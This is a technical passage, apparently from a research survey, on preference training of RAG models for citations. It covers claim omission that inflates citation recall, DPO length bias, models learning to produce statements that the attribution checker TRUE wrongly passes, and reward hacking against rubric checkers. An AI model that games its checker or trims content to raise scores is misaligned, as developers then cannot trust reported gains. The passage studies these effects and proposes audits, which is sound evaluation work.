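A model can raise its citation score by leaving out claims, without refusing any questions. Suppose an answer makes ten claims, each in its own sentence with a citation. The cited documents support seven of them, and those seven are also correct, so citation recall is 70%. Deleting the three unsupported claims raises recall to 100% with little loss to the reader. Deleting four of the supported claims as well keeps recall at 100%, but leaves the answer with three correct claims instead of seven.

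Recall is an average, so it tends to rise when the model drops a claim that is less likely than the others to have support. A model trained only to maximize expected recall would do best by making only the one claim it could support most reliably. Filtering the training data can have a similar effect. If every claim has an independent 70% chance of support, a three-claim answer has perfect recall 34% of the time and a ten-claim answer only 3% of the time. A filter that keeps only perfectly cited answers therefore favors short ones, even though their claims are no more reliable. PA-RAG's filter avoids this by also requiring each response to contain every expected short answer.

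The number of supported, correct claims per answer, which is 7, 7 and 3 for the three versions above, is useful to report alongside the citation scores. Used alone, it would reward ever longer answers. Research on factuality often combines accuracy and quantity in a score called F1@K, where $K$ is the number of supported claims that counts as a full answer. If the sources support $S$ of an answer's $T$ claims, precision is $S/T$, recall is $S/K$ up to a maximum of 1, and F1@K is their harmonic mean.

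| Version of the answer | Supported claims | Citation recall | F1@10 | F1@3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ten claims, seven supported | 7 | 70% | 0.70 | 0.82 |
| Three unsupported claims deleted | 7 | 100% | 0.82 | 1.00 |
| Four supported claims deleted too | 3 | 100% | 0.46 | 1.00 |

Whether the shortest version is penalized depends on $K$. Researchers often set $K$ to the median number of claims in the answers they compare, so it can change when they add another model. Amatya, Setty and colleagues (2026) found in *Do Factuality Methods Make LLMs More Factual?* that this could shift F1@K by more than 0.1 for identical answers. A plain count of claims doesn't depend on which other models are compared.

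### Completeness after citation training

Training on preference pairs that differ only in their citations has left completeness almost unchanged. Across three models and four question sets, PA-RAG's citation stage lowered the share of expected short answers found in the output in 3 of 12 comparisons, by at most 0.4 points, and raised it in the other 9, by up to 1.1 points. These pairs end at the citation, so the loss never compares answers with different amounts of content.

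Citation precision rose in all 12 comparisons, but recall fell in two, both with Llama-3-8B. On Natural Questions, recall fell from 82.9 to 81.3. Wu and colleagues suggest that the model becomes stricter about which documents are relevant. (Their appendix says this lowers precision, but the results show lower recall.) A stricter model removes useless citations, but it may also remove C from "The tower is 324 metres tall and stands on the Champ de Mars (B, C)", and B alone doesn't support the whole sentence. In that case, recall falls because a citation is missing, even though the answer contains the same information.

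SelfCite's preference training also left average answer correctness almost unchanged, including for the model trained on automatically labelled citations (64.6 before, 64.7 after). Correctness changed more on single tasks, with LongCite-8B falling from 69.3 to 67.5 on HotpotQA, where its citations improved most, and rising from 64.0 to 66.0 on the Chinese question set DuReader. The larger loss came before preference training, when SFT on the automatically labelled citations lowered Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct's correctness from 71.7 to 64.6. Chuang and colleagues attribute this drop to the lack of general instruction data in the SFT data.

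The two clearest cases of citations improving while answers lost content are the SFT baseline in APO and Mistral-7B after DPO in A3. Both are on ELI5, where answers are a paragraph long, and in both the share of expected claims included in the answers fell by about two and a half points.

APO's omission pairs are meant to prevent such losses, but training without them lowered completeness on ASQA by only 1.4 points. The choice of documents had a much larger effect. When Li and colleagues gave the trained model five passages selected for containing the answers, the share of expected short answers in its responses rose from 40.5% to 52.4%. A low completeness score may therefore result from poor retrieval. Li and colleagues also classed 18.7% of the errors in 50 faulty responses as omissions, some of which were missing citations. They had selected those responses with an attribution checker,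 which can't detect missing facts, so the sample probably underrepresents omitted facts.

### Trust-Align's mixed scores

Song and colleagues report that, compared with other methods, Trust-Align improved answer correctness for all nine models on QAMPARI, but for only five on ELI5 and two on ASQA. They attribute the mixed results to refusals, since declining an answerable question lowers a model's score. In their example, Llama-3.2-3B trained with Trust-Align scored slightly higher per answered question on ASQA than the same model trained with FRONT, another citation method (54.6 against 52.9), but it answered fewer questions.

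That explanation is incomplete because FRONT's average includes a zero for every unanswerable question that the model answered, and it answered nearly all of them. For the answerable questions that each model answered, the published scores imply that Trust-Align's answers contained 74% of the claims the documents support and FRONT's contained 79%. Trust-Align's answers were somewhat less complete but much better cited.

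The comparison with SFT on the same chosen responses is more favorable. The next table shows the same calculation for all nine models on ASQA.

| Model | Answerable questions answered, SFT / DPO | Supported claims included, SFT / DPO |
|---|---|---|
| Llama-2-7B | 546 / 468 | 66.8% / 68.9% |
| Llama-3.2-1B | 450 / 307 | 61.6% / 63.2% |
| Llama-3.2-3B | 481 / 543 | 64.2% / 74.3% |
| Llama-3-8B | 489 / 416 | 67.7% / 74.2% |
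| Qwen-2.5-0.5B | 547 / 486 | 49.6% / 67.2% |
| Qwen-2.5-1.5B | 516 / 495 | 57.9% / 69.1% |
| Qwen-2.5-3B | 504 / 371 | 62.0% / 80.3% |
| Qwen-2.5-7B | 461 / 436 | 67.6% / 74.1% |
| Phi-3.5-mini | 467 / 467 | 68.9% / 69.4% |

DPO made every model's answers more complete, by about 8 points on average. Most models answered fewer questions after DPO, and keeping the easier ones may explain part of the gain, but it can't explain all of it. Qwen-2.5-0.5B answered 61 fewer answerable questions after DPO than after SFT, yet the shares of expected claims its answers covered added up to 327 over the whole test set, compared with 271 after SFT. This total also rose for four other models. Trust-Align's training pairs mark answers that miss expected claims as rejected, which probably accounts for much of the gain. Longer answers could also contribute, because DPO tends to lengthen what a model writes.

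### DPO's length bias

Park, Ermon and colleagues (2024), in *Disentangling Length from Quality in Direct Preference Optimization*, trained the 2.8-billion-parameter Pythia model on two sets of human preferences. The chosen responses were only slightly longer than the rejected ones, averaging 79.6 tokens against 75.7 in the dialogue data and 37.9 against 35.2 in the summarization data. After DPO, the model's responses were about twice as long on average, far outside the usual range of lengths in the training data.

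The loss rewards any difference that separates chosen from rejected responses and sets no limit on how far the model takes it. Responses grew even longer with a smaller β, which weakens the penalty for departing from the reference model. More recently, *BA-DPO* (2026) found that DPO on human preferences lengthened answers by 96 tokens in a 0.5-billion-parameter model and by 68 tokens in an 8-billion-parameter model.

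In RAG, a longer answer can look more complete than it is. The usual test on ASQA checks whether the expected words occur somewhere in the response, so adding text can never lower the score. *Style-Debiased DPO* (2026) reports an extreme case in a model trained to learn new facts. On one test, 18% of the model's answers exceeded 1,000 words, and in a sample of 300 of these, 95% of the sentences repeated the same one or two sentences. The judge still marked 98.8% of the very long answers correct, because it only checked whether they contained the expected answer.

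Automatic pipelines can introduce a much larger length difference than the human data contained. *Exploring the Limits of the Delta Learning Hypothesis* (2026) examined pairs in which a stronger model writes the chosen response and a weaker one writes the rejected response, similar to those in Trust-Align and part of PA-RAG. The chosen response was longer in 82% of pairs with Qwen3-4B and Qwen3-0.6B, typically by about 500 characters, and in 87% with two Gemma 2 models. With the 7B and 1B OLMo 2 models, neither response was usually longer. Because the difference varies with the models used, developers have to measure it in each new dataset.

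### When the judge prefers longer text

Using a language model to label the pairs can introduce the same bias. *Judging the Judges* (2026) compared judges on pairs with one padded response. On a scale where positive numbers mean a preference for the longer response, Llama 3.3 70B scored +0.44 and Gemini 2.5 Pro +0.40, while GPT-4o was almost neutral at −0.04 and Claude Sonnet 4 slightly preferred the shorter response, at −0.12. A preference for length isn't always a mistake. *Explaining Length Bias in LLM-Based Preference Evaluations*, by Hu, Song and colleagues, separates the part of a win rate that reflects qualities such as correctness from the part that reflects how much information a response contains.

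Bao, Denny and colleagues (2026), in *RLearner-LLM*, argue that this bias leads DPO to reward fluent text over sound reasoning. Their models explain the answers to multiple-choice questions in biology, medicine and law, without retrieved documents. With GPT-4o-mini as the judge, explanations from Llama-2-13B after SFT beat those from a DPO version by 69 to 31. But on one biology test, the DPO version's explanations covered more of the correct answer (0.87 against 0.81) and took 5.8 seconds to generate instead of 19.9, which roughly indicates how much shorter they were.

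GPT-4o-mini also preferred its own explanations to those of a trained Qwen3-8B by 95 to 5. Bao and colleagues attribute this to the same bias, but GPT-4o-mini was judging its own work, and its explanations may have been better.

One approach is to choose preference pairs using both a quality score from a language model and an entailment score, which measures whether the explanation implies the correct answer. On a biology test, Gemma 4 E4B's entailment score rose from 0.21 to 0.35, but its coverage of the correct answer fell from 0.75 to 0.65. For Qwen3-8B, coverage rose from 0.74 to 0.83 while entailment fell from 0.20 to 0.18. A higher entailment score therefore does not guarantee a complete answer.

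### How factuality training changes the number of claims

Training for factual accuracy raises the same problem, and researchers in that field more often count claims. Amatya and colleagues retrained Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct with five published methods. The models answered from memory, and an automatic checker then looked for support in web search results. The table gives averages for biographies. Precision is the average of each answer's score, so it differs from the ratio of the two counts.

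| Method | Main training algorithm | Claims | Supported claims | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | none | 27.6 | 12.0 | 35.1% |
| FLAME | DPO | 23.5 | 10.6 | 33.8% |
| FactAlign | KTO | 27.1 | 11.7 | 34.3% |
| KnowRL | GRPO | 29.8 | 11.3 | 28.1% |
| FactGRPO | a variant of GRPO | 25.4 | 10.1 | 34.2% |
| FAITH | PPO, an older reinforcement learning method | 0.6 | 0.4 | 37.4% |

In an extreme case of the deletion example, FAITH had the highest precision because its answers to biography requests had shrunk to a word or a short sentence. Its training rewards brief answers to factual questions, and the model also gave brief answers to requests that need a page of text.

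FLAME is closer to the methods in citation research because it ranks responses by the share of their claims that are supported and trains on the resulting pairs. Its answers contained 15% fewer claims than the original model's, with no gain in precision. DPO was probably not the main cause of the drop in claims, since Amatya and colleagues found that the alignment stage hardly changed any method's long-answer scores. They suggest that SFT had already set the length and format. They trained each method only once and on smaller budgets than the original papers used, so the small differences in the table are uncertain.

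Rewarding more claims can also fail, because a model can add true statements that don't answer the question. *Learning to Reason for Factuality* (2025), which introduced the method that Amatya and colleagues call FactGRPO, tested several rewards:

- A reward for precision alone raised precision by 24.7 points, but a judge preferred the trained model's answers to the original's only 43.5% of the time.
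- Adding a reward for detail raised precision and the number of supported claims further, but lowered the win rate to 36.9%, because the model padded its answers with general facts.
- Combining precision with a reward for relevance raised precision by 23.1 points and the number of supported claims by 23%, with a win rate of 54.4%.
- Adding a large reward for detail to that combination produced 88% more claims than the original model, and the win rate fell to 45.7%.

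Amatya and colleagues used a tenth of the training and did not reproduce these gains. They found irrelevant claims in about two fifths of the biographies written by each model that gave long answers. Excluding these claims lowered precision by 4 to 7 points on biographies and by 11 to 15 points on general requests. These drops are upper limits, because human annotators agreed with only 55% of the exclusions they checked.

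Cited answers can contain the same kind of padding. In one of PA-RAG's examples, the question is who played Ingrid in the television series *Dr. Quinn, Medicine Woman*. The trained model correctly names both actresses, then adds a cited sentence about who played another character. The extra sentence does not lower citation recall or exact match.

### Training for complete answers without padding

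Completeness pairs are the most direct remedy for omissions, as long as the incomplete response isn't always the shorter one. In a PA-RAG example that avoids this problem, the question is about the name of the pirate in the cartoon *SpongeBob*, and the expected names are Patchy and Burger Beard. The rejected response names only Patchy, but it isn't short because it adds the detail that he is president of a fan club.

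The same idea works for the Eiffel Tower question about the builder, date and height. The chosen response would be "Gustave Eiffel's company finished the Eiffel Tower in March 1889 (A). The tower is 324 metres tall (B)." The rejected response would keep the first sentence and replace the second with "The tower stands on the Champ de Mars (C)." Both responses have perfect citations and almost the same length, so the main difference to learn from is the missing height. In other pairs, the chosen response should be the shorter one, and the rejected response should be a complete answer with an irrelevant sentence added. Together, these pairs would reward relevant content rather than length, although no published experiment has tested this combination for cited answers.

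Matching response lengths by cutting useful sentences would be counterproductive. *Reward Bias Substitution* (2026) describes earlier work in which balancing lengths made a reward model less dependent on length but also less accurate. The model's failure rate more than doubled on prompts for which people preferred the longer response.

A developer can also correct for length in the loss. Park and colleagues subtract $\alpha |y|$ from the reward, where $|y|$ is the number of tokens in the response, and repeat the derivation of DPO. The result is

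$$-\log \sigma\Big( \beta\,[\rho(y_w) - \rho(y_l)] + \alpha\,(|y_w| - |y_l|) \Big).$$

The extra term changes how much the model learns from each pair. With α = 0.01, a pair whose chosen response is 50 tokens longer starts with a margin of 0.5 and a weight of 0.378, compared with a weight of 0.5 without the term. If the chosen response is 50 tokens shorter, the weight is 0.622. In the dialogue experiment, the corrected models beat ordinary DPO models of similar response length by nearly 20 percentage points in comparisons judged by GPT-4.

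The right strength is hard to find. In *BA-DPO*'s tests, this correction removed 77% to 89% of the added length, but the model then preferred the shorter response even where people did not. Bao and colleagues' length penalty is too weak. It subtracts 0.002 from an explanation's score per 100 words, and two explanations must differ by at least 0.05 to form a pair, so length alone could create a pair only if they differed by at least 2,500 words.

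*Enhancing Reliability across Short and Long-Form QA via Reinforcement Learning* (2025) uses a reward equal to the number of claims in an answer divided by the number in the original model's answer, capped at 1. If the original answer had ten claims, an answer with three would receive 0.3 and one with twenty would receive 1. The researchers added this reward because their models had learned to avoid errors by saying very little. In a RAG system, the count should include only relevant claims that the documents support, or the model could earn the reward by adding irrelevant or unsupported ones.

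Developers who use any of these methods still need to measure what the answers contain. For answerable questions, they can report the average number of words, claims, supported claims, and supported claims that match the expected answer, before and after training. They also have to state how they score answers without any claims. FAITH's precision on general requests was 10.1% when these answers were counted as zero and 78.1% when they were left out.

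## When one attribution checker both trains and scores the model

Most studies of preference training for citations report scores from TRUE, ALCE's attribution checker. Three of them also used TRUE to help choose the training data. For a model trained on such data, a higher score could mean either that it more often cites documents that support its statements, or that it more often produces statements and citations that TRUE wrongly accepts.

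| Study | What selected or labelled the pairs | What scored the result | Same checker in both roles |
|---|---|---|---|
| PA-RAG | TRUE for citations, word matching for completeness | TRUE and word matching | yes |
| Trust-Align | TRUE, through the evaluation metrics | the same metrics | yes |
| A3 | TRUE for the chosen answers, mostly random edits for the rejected ones | TRUE | for the chosen answers |
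| APO | a Self-RAG critic, then instructions to write good or bad sentences | TRUE | no |
| SelfCite | the model's own probabilities | GPT-4o | no |
| RAGferee (reward models only) | DeepSeek-V3 | a test set labelled by DeepSeek-V3, and two outside benchmarks | in one test of three |

Trust-Align has the most overlap between training and scoring. It uses the attribution checker TRUE to help determine which questions are answerable, which documents the chosen response cites, and how severe the citation errors in a rejected response are. It then uses TRUE again to compute the trained model's citation score.

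In PA-RAG, the overlap between training and evaluation extends to completeness. Wu and colleagues keep a chosen response only if it contains every expected short answer word for word, and they test the finished model the same way. They also publish citation scores for their training pairs as a sign that the chosen and rejected responses differ enough. In the citation pairs, the chosen responses score 100 on recall and precision, and the rejected ones score about 27 and 13. But every chosen citation had passed TRUE's check, so the perfect score was guaranteed and is no evidence that the citations are right.

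A shared checker also affects comparisons between methods. On ASQA, PA-RAG's version of Llama-2-13B has a citation recall of 80.7, compared with 58.8 for Self-RAG 13B, which was not trained using TRUE. Wang and colleagues, who built A3, emphasize that their Mistral-7B beats GPT-4 on ASQA, with a recall of 84.4 against 73.0. Both trained models probably cite better than the systems they beat, but some of their lead may come from learning what TRUE accepts.

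### How a gain of 2 points can read as 9.8

Suppose a checker passes 90% of supported statements and 20% of unsupported ones. If $p$ is the true share of supported statements, $a$ the pass rate for supported statements and $b$ the pass rate for unsupported ones, the measured score is

$$m = a\,p + b\,(1-p).$$

The numbers in this table are invented.

| | True support | Supported statements that pass | Unsupported statements that pass | Measured score |
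|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 70% | 90% | 20% | 69.0% |
| After training, if the checker's error rates stay the same | 72% | 90% | 20% | 70.4% |
| After training, if the model has learned what the checker accepts | 72% | 90% | 50% | 78.8% |

Before training, the score is almost exactly right, because about as many supported statements fail as unsupported ones pass. In the last row, the measured gain is 9.8 points and the real gain is 2. Of the measured gain, only 1.8 points come from supported statements, and the other 8.0 come from unsupported statements that now pass.

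Correcting for known error rates doesn't solve the problem if the rates date from before training. Solving the formula for $p$ gives

$$p = \frac{m-b}{a-b}.$$

With the checker's old error rates, the corrected score after training is (0.788 − 0.2) / 0.7, or 84%, which is further from the truth than the raw score. With the new rates, it is (0.788 − 0.5) / 0.4, or 72%. Correcting the score therefore requires measuring the checker's errors again on the trained model's answers.

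Preference training can raise $b$ because a false pass looks the same as a true one when a program builds the pairs. If the checker tends to accept any document that repeats the statement's key words, the chosen responses will contain many such citations, and the model will learn to produce more of them. PA-RAG's search through up to 31 sets of documents makes this worse. If the checker wrongly passed each set 2% of the time and its errors were independent, it would pass at least one wrong set in

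$$1 - 0.98^{31} \approx 47\%$$

of the cases where no set supports the statement. The real figure must be lower, since many of the sets overlap and the checker will tend to judge them alike. But it will be higher than the 2% for a single check.

### How accurate the checkers are

The hypothetical checker judges 87% of statements correctly before the model is trained, which is close to TRUE's 85.1% agreement with people on citation recall. An overall figure like this does not separate false passes from false failures, and the false passes are the errors that training can exploit.

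Coman and colleagues provide newer figures for judges that compare whole responses. They tested their RAGferee reward models on benchmarks including ContextualJudgeBench, which has 2,000 pairs of responses and a separate score for each kind of fault. Models that answer in text see each pair in both orders and must choose the better response both times, so guessing scores 25%. The chance score is 50% for reward models, which rate each response separately.

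| Judge | Score from guessing | Faithful answers | Faithful summaries | Complete answers | Refusing unanswerable questions |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 25 | 34.8 | 34.8 | 23.2 | 43.2 |
| Llama-3.1-70B | 25 | 58.0 | 48.4 | 38.0 | 48.0 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 25 | 72.0 | 50.4 | 41.2 | 52.0 |
| OpenAI o1 | 25 | 84.4 | 59.2 | 48.4 | 48.4 |
| General reward model, 27B | 50 | 76.8 | 61.2 | 64.4 | 23.2 |
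| RAGferee reward model, 24B | 50 | 87.2 | 75.6 | 65.6 | 81.6 |

Even the best judges missed about one unfaithful answer in seven. All except the smallest did much worse on summaries, where a response draws on more of the source. They also detected missing information less reliably than unsupported information. The general reward model did far worse than chance on unanswerable questions because it scored attempted answers higher than correct refusals. These judges date from 2025 or earlier, so a 2026 model may well do better, but a developer who wants to use one has to test its accuracy. AttributionBench and LLM-AggreFact, two public collections of claims and sources with human labels, are suitable for this and closer to the task of judging a single citation.

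The errors also follow patterns. TRUE can't mark support as partial, and in experiments by Abbas and colleagues, checkers often missed a changed date. Training a model against such a checker can reward statements that are supported except for one wrong detail.

Some very low scores probably result from citations written in a form that the scoring program does not recognize, rather than from poor support. In tests by Song and colleagues, Claude 3.5 Sonnet had a citation F1 of 10.7 on ExpertQA with prompting alone, while GPT-4 scored 69.8 and a trained Qwen-2.5 model with half a billion parameters scored 35.1. Reading twenty of Claude's answers would show whether the program missed its citations.

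### Training on one checker and testing on another

RAGferee shows how much a result can depend on who labelled the test. The table compares its largest reward model with the general 27-billion-parameter model.

| Test | Source of the labels | RAGferee | General model | RAGferee's lead |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 500 held-out pairs | DeepSeek-V3, as in training | 81.8 | 57.0 | +24.8 |
| ContextualJudgeBench | human annotation and model-made edits | 75.2 | 59.7 | +15.5 |
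| RAG-RewardBench | fully synthetic data | 61.5 | 74.1 | −12.6 |

The lead is largest on the held-out pairs, which DeepSeek-V3 labelled along with the training data. These pairs also use the same kinds of questions and documents as the training data, so the shared labelling model accounts for only part of the difference. Coman and colleagues acknowledge that relying on one labelling model may introduce bias and suggest using several. They did not compare DeepSeek-V3's labels with human judgments.

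The experiments on citations are more reassuring. Wang and colleagues built a second version of A3's data, filtered with another entailment model, ModernBERT, instead of TRUE. They fine-tuned Llama-3.1-8B on each version with SFT and scored both models with TRUE. They also varied whether the irrelevant passages in the input came from scientific papers in other fields, the same field or the same subfield. Each cell gives citation recall and then precision on ASQA.

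| Irrelevant passages from | Filtered by TRUE | Filtered by ModernBERT |
|---|---|---|
| Other fields | 81.7 / 80.0 | 80.5 / 80.2 |
| The same field | 81.5 / 80.6 | 81.0 / 80.9 |
| The same subfield | 77.2 / 76.5 | 78.4 / 77.6 |

If the model had gained much by learning TRUE's particular errors, replacing the filter should have lowered its scores. Averaged over the three rows, recall was 80.1 with TRUE's filter and 80.0 with ModernBERT's, and precision was slightly higher with ModernBERT's. (Wang and colleagues conclude that ModernBERT's filter lowers performance, but these averages hardly support that.)

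The test has limits, though. The two filters kept similar numbers of examples, 14,500 and 14,790, so they may have kept mostly the same ones. Both are entailment models and may share weaknesses. The experiment also covers only SFT, in which the checker discards bad examples. Preference training on pairs like PA-RAG's also uses the checker to decide which of two citations is better, so the checker's errors have more influence.

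A comparison in Trust-Align points the other way. With TRUE as the judge, Llama-2-7B cited worse after DPO on pairs that GPT-4 had corrected than after DPO on Trust-Align's own pairs. With the GPT-4 pairs, its citation F1 on ASQA was 78.5, slightly below the 79.6 it reached after only SFT on Trust-Align's chosen responses. Human ratings of the models' answers could show whether GPT-4's corrections were worse or whether training on TRUE's verdicts gave an advantage when TRUE was also the judge.

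Gains from preference training persist when the scorer was not used to build the preference pairs. Li and colleagues used TRUE only to score APO's models and found that citation F1 rose on all three of their test sets, including by 9.2 points on StrategyQA, whose questions require unstated reasoning steps.

SelfCite's gains held up when GPT-4o evaluated the citations. That evaluation also showed that the model cited excessively when trained without length balancing. SelfCite's own score probably would not have revealed this problem, because it hardly penalizes useless citations. Using that score to choose among the trained model's citation lists raised the average F1, as measured with GPT-4o, further from 77.9 to 79.1, so the score could still be used to find better citations after training.

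*Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2026) measures the growth of false passes more directly. One model checks medical and scientific responses against lists of criteria to provide the reward, while a separate panel of models judges the same responses by majority vote. The researchers compared a weak checker, GPT-4o-mini, which agreed with the panel on 76% to 82% of judgments, with a strong one, GPT-OSS-120B, which agreed on 92%. Every 25 training steps, they counted how many of the checker's newly credited criteria were rejected by the panel. With the weak checker, the reward clearly diverged from the panel's score. The strong checker reduced the gap, but the panel still rejected some newly credited criteria throughout training.

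In the invented example, about 82% of the new credit would be false by this measure. The weak checker's agreement with its panel is similar to TRUE's agreement with people, but DPO on TRUE's labels would not necessarily go equally wrong. In reinforcement learning, the model keeps producing new responses for the checker to judge, so training can uncover new errors by the checker and reinforce them repeatedly. In PA-RAG and Trust-Align, the checker labels a fixed set of responses, so DPO can reinforce only the errors in that set and whatever the model generalizes from them.

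A study of reasoning provides a good design for testing citation checkers. Sun, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Investigating the Interplay between Contextual and Parametric Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness under Optimization*, examined whether a model's written reasoning reflects how it reaches its answer. Four of their metrics alter the reasoning and measure the effect on the answer:

- cutting the reasoning short
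- inserting a mistake
- replacing the text with meaningless symbols
- paraphrasing it, which should leave the answer unchanged

For each metric, Sun and colleagues sampled several pieces of reasoning per question, paired the highest-scoring with the lowest-scoring, and trained a model on these pairs. They then scored the trained model on the other metrics. Across three models of 4 to 8 billion parameters and two training methods, a gain on one of the four metrics carried over to another in 45 of 72 cases on one dataset and 51 of 72 on the other. Training for the inserted-mistakes metric lowered the paraphrasing score in 8 of 12 cases. The researchers suggest that this is because the paraphrasing metric rewards a model for keeping its answer, while the inserted-mistakes metric rewards it for changing the answer.

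These figures are about reasoning, so they can't show how often citation gains carry over, but the same grid would work for citations. A developer could build one set of pairs with TRUE, one with a language model as the judge and one with SelfCite's probabilities, then score each trained model with all three methods and with human readers. A useful summary is the model's gain under a judge that wasn't used in its training, divided by the gain under that same judge when the model is trained on the judge's labels. For two of their metrics, Sun and colleagues recovered more than 80% of the direct gain by training on a different kind of metric. A much lower share for citations would suggest that the model had learned mainly to score well on the checker used in its training.

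### The case for sharing a checker

Wu and colleagues justify using TRUE by citing the ALCE researchers' finding that its outputs correlate with human judgment. This is a reasonable argument for labeling data with it. Paying people to check tens of thousands of citations would be expensive, and a checker that is right most of the time will usually score the better citation higher.

TRUE's agreement with human judgments is a weaker argument for using it to score the trained model, because Gao and colleagues measured that agreement on answers from models that had not been trained on its outputs. In the invented example, the checker's accuracy falls from 87% to about 79% after training, even though the checker hasn't changed, because the trained model writes more of the kinds of statements the checker gets wrong.

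Keeping TRUE also makes it easier to compare results with earlier work, because researchers have used it since 2023. This is a reason to report a second checker's scores alongside TRUE's rather than in place of them. Doing so requires no new training and only one more pass over the finished answers.

The human checks in these studies are too narrow to show how large the inflation is. Li and colleagues examined 50 APO responses, all of which TRUE had flagged, so their sample can't reveal statements that TRUE wrongly passed. It could have revealed statements that TRUE wrongly failed, but the published categories, which include fabrications and faulty attributions (26.4%), add up to 100% without a category for these.

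The audit in A3 has the opposite selection, because the students read only examples that had passed TRUE's filter. They found insufficient support in 22 of 100 (95% confidence interval about 15% to 31%). The correlation between the students' ratings was 0.72, so some of the disagreement with TRUE may reflect disagreement among people. The audit covered GPT-4's answers in the training data, not the trained model's answers.

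### Citations added after the fact

Even a perfect attribution checker would miss what Wallat and colleagues call post-rationalization, in which a model chooses a citation to fit an answer it already has.

In two of APO's baselines, the model first answers without any documents, and TRUE then links each statement to a retrieved document. The stronger baseline looks for the document that best supports each statement, and its citation F1 was 33.6 on ASQA and 12.2 on ELI5. So about a third of the statements on ASQA counted as correctly cited, although the model had not seen the documents. Song and colleagues tried similar baselines on other models, and the ASQA scores ranged from 0 to 36.

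APO's own answers can also contain citations added after the model has finished. If a statement has no citation, a program copies the citations of the nearest cited statement after it. This can raise citation recall, because an uncited statement always scores 0. But the model did not choose these citations, so their score doesn't show what it learned.

The training data may encourage the habit too, because in PA-RAG and Trust-Align a program corrects or chooses the citations after the claims are written. Both methods therefore teach the model which document agrees with a finished claim. They may also teach it to read the documents more carefully, but we can't tell from their scores.

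SelfCite comes closer to measuring influence. Its score is the sum of two parts. With $C$ as the whole context, $E$ as the cited sentences and $s$ as the statement, they are

$$\text{drop} = \log p(s \mid C) - \log p(s \mid C \setminus E), \qquad \text{hold} = \log p(s \mid E) - \log p(s \mid C).$$

The drop is large if the statement becomes much less probable without the cited text, and the hold is high if the cited text alone keeps the statement probable. In the earlier example, removing document B lowers the probability of "The tower is 324 metres tall" from 0.5 to 0.01, a drop of about 3.9. If the model gives "The Eiffel Tower is in Paris" a probability of 0.98 with document A and 0.97 without it, the drop is only about 0.01. An attribution checker should still pass the citation because document A supports the statement, even though the model could evidently have produced the statement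 without it.

The drop can be small even when the model relied on the document. If another document also gave the height, removing B would change little. Removing all the documents that contain the fact solves this problem, but this requires finding them first.

SelfCite scores a citation list by how much the response's probability drops when the cited text is removed (the drop) and how well it holds up when only the cited text is kept (the hold). On HotpotQA, choosing citation lists by the drop alone raised LongCite-8B's F1 from 64.1 to 66.6. Using the hold alone raised it to 67.0, and using their sum raised it to 68.8. But SelfCite's training rewards citing text that influenced the response, while GPT-4o judged the citations only on whether they supported it. The published gains therefore do not show whether training made the model more likely to cite the text it used.

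ContextCite, an earlier method, estimates influence by removing random parts of the context many times and fitting a linear regression to the changes in the response's probability. With 256 removals, its citations for Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct reached an average F1 of 68.9 on LongBench-Cite, compared with 19.7 when the model was prompted to write its own citations. Text that influences a statement therefore often supports it, though supporting text need not influence the statement, as the example about Paris shows.

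### A second checker and a blind human sample

A developer who has trained a model with one checker can find out how much of the gain is real in five steps:

1. Choose a second checker that has no part in building the pairs, tuning the settings or selecting the checkpoint.
2. Score the model's answers before and after training with both checkers, on the same questions and documents.
3. For each version of the model, pick responses at random and one statement from each, until there are 200 statements that the training checker passed and 200 that it failed.
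4. Mix all 800 statements and have people judge whether the cited documents support them, without showing them the checker's verdict or which version wrote the statement.
5. Use the human judgments to correct the training checker's score for each version separately.

The second checker should be of a different kind from the first, such as a large language model if the first was an entailment model. Adding more checkers helps little if they make the same mistakes. If every two judges' errors have a correlation of $\rho$, then $n$ judges are worth about

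$$\frac{n}{1+(n-1)\rho}$$

independent ones. *Checking the Checkers* (2026), a survey of research on faulty verifiers, lists a paper with the title "Nine judges, two effective votes". By this formula, nine judges are worth two if the correlation is about 0.44.

Suppose the second checker in the invented example starts with the same error rates as the first, but training raises its false pass rate to only 35%, compared with 50% for the first. Its score would rise from 69.0% to 74.6%, a gain of 5.6 points. The difference from the first checker's gain of 9.8 points reveals a problem, but the second checker still overstates the real gain of 2 points, and only the human sample can correct that error.

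For the correction, let $f$ be the share of passed statements that people find unsupported, and $g$ the share of failed statements that they find supported. The estimate of true support is

$$\hat p = m\,(1-f) + (1-m)\,g.$$

In the example, $f$ is 8.7% before training and 17.8% after, so readers would find about 17 false passes in the first 200 and about 36 in the second 200. The value of $g$ is 22.6% before and 34.0% after. Putting these values into the formula gives the correct 70% and 72%.

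With 200 passes and 200 failures judged per version, and enough automatic scores to make the error in $m$ negligible, the 95% margin on the difference between the two versions is about ±5.5 points. This margin is narrow enough to reject the measured gain of 9.8 points, but too wide to distinguish a gain of 2 from no gain. Narrowing it to ±2 points would take more than 5,000 judgments, even with the best division between passes and failures. The 800 judgments can therefore be used to check for serious inflation, but not to rank similar methods.

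The test set may also be too small. ASQA has 948 questions, so sampling one statement per response would yield only about 200 failures at a pass rate of 78.8%. Sampling several statements per response would yield more, but they tend to share the same errors, so each would add less information.

Human judgments also need checking, so at least two people should judge each statement, with a third to settle disagreements. They should see the question and the preceding sentences so that they know what words like "it" refer to. *Are Fake Citations a Form of Reward Hacking?* (2026) warns that every audit has its own error rate. In that study, a language model looks up references on the live web, and its judgments can become less reliable over time. In RAG, saving the exact documents that the answering model received avoids this problem.

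The study also describes a proposal by Roth and colleagues to plant detectable opportunities for cheating in a test. To test citations, a developer could add a document that repeats the key words of an expected answer but doesn't state the fact. Any citation of that document for the fact is wrong, so the developer can count these errors before and after training without a checker or a human reader.

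If the developer uses the human judgments to improve the training, they need a fresh sample for the final test. *Verifier Errors in RLVR* (2026) does this in an experiment with a deliberately faulty checker, which looks at only the last part of an answer and so rewards some wrong answers as highly as correct ones. The researchers use audits to correct the training and divide their 1,024 tasks into 608 for training, 208 for calibration and 208 for testing. They know the correct answer to every task, so they can measure the gain in reward and the gain in correctness separately.

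Finally, a developer who wants to know whether the model uses its sources can take the 200 passed statements from each version and measure how much each statement's probability drops when the cited documents are removed. If more statements pass after training but fewer depend on the documents they cite, the model has become better at finding documents that agree with its statements rather than at using them.
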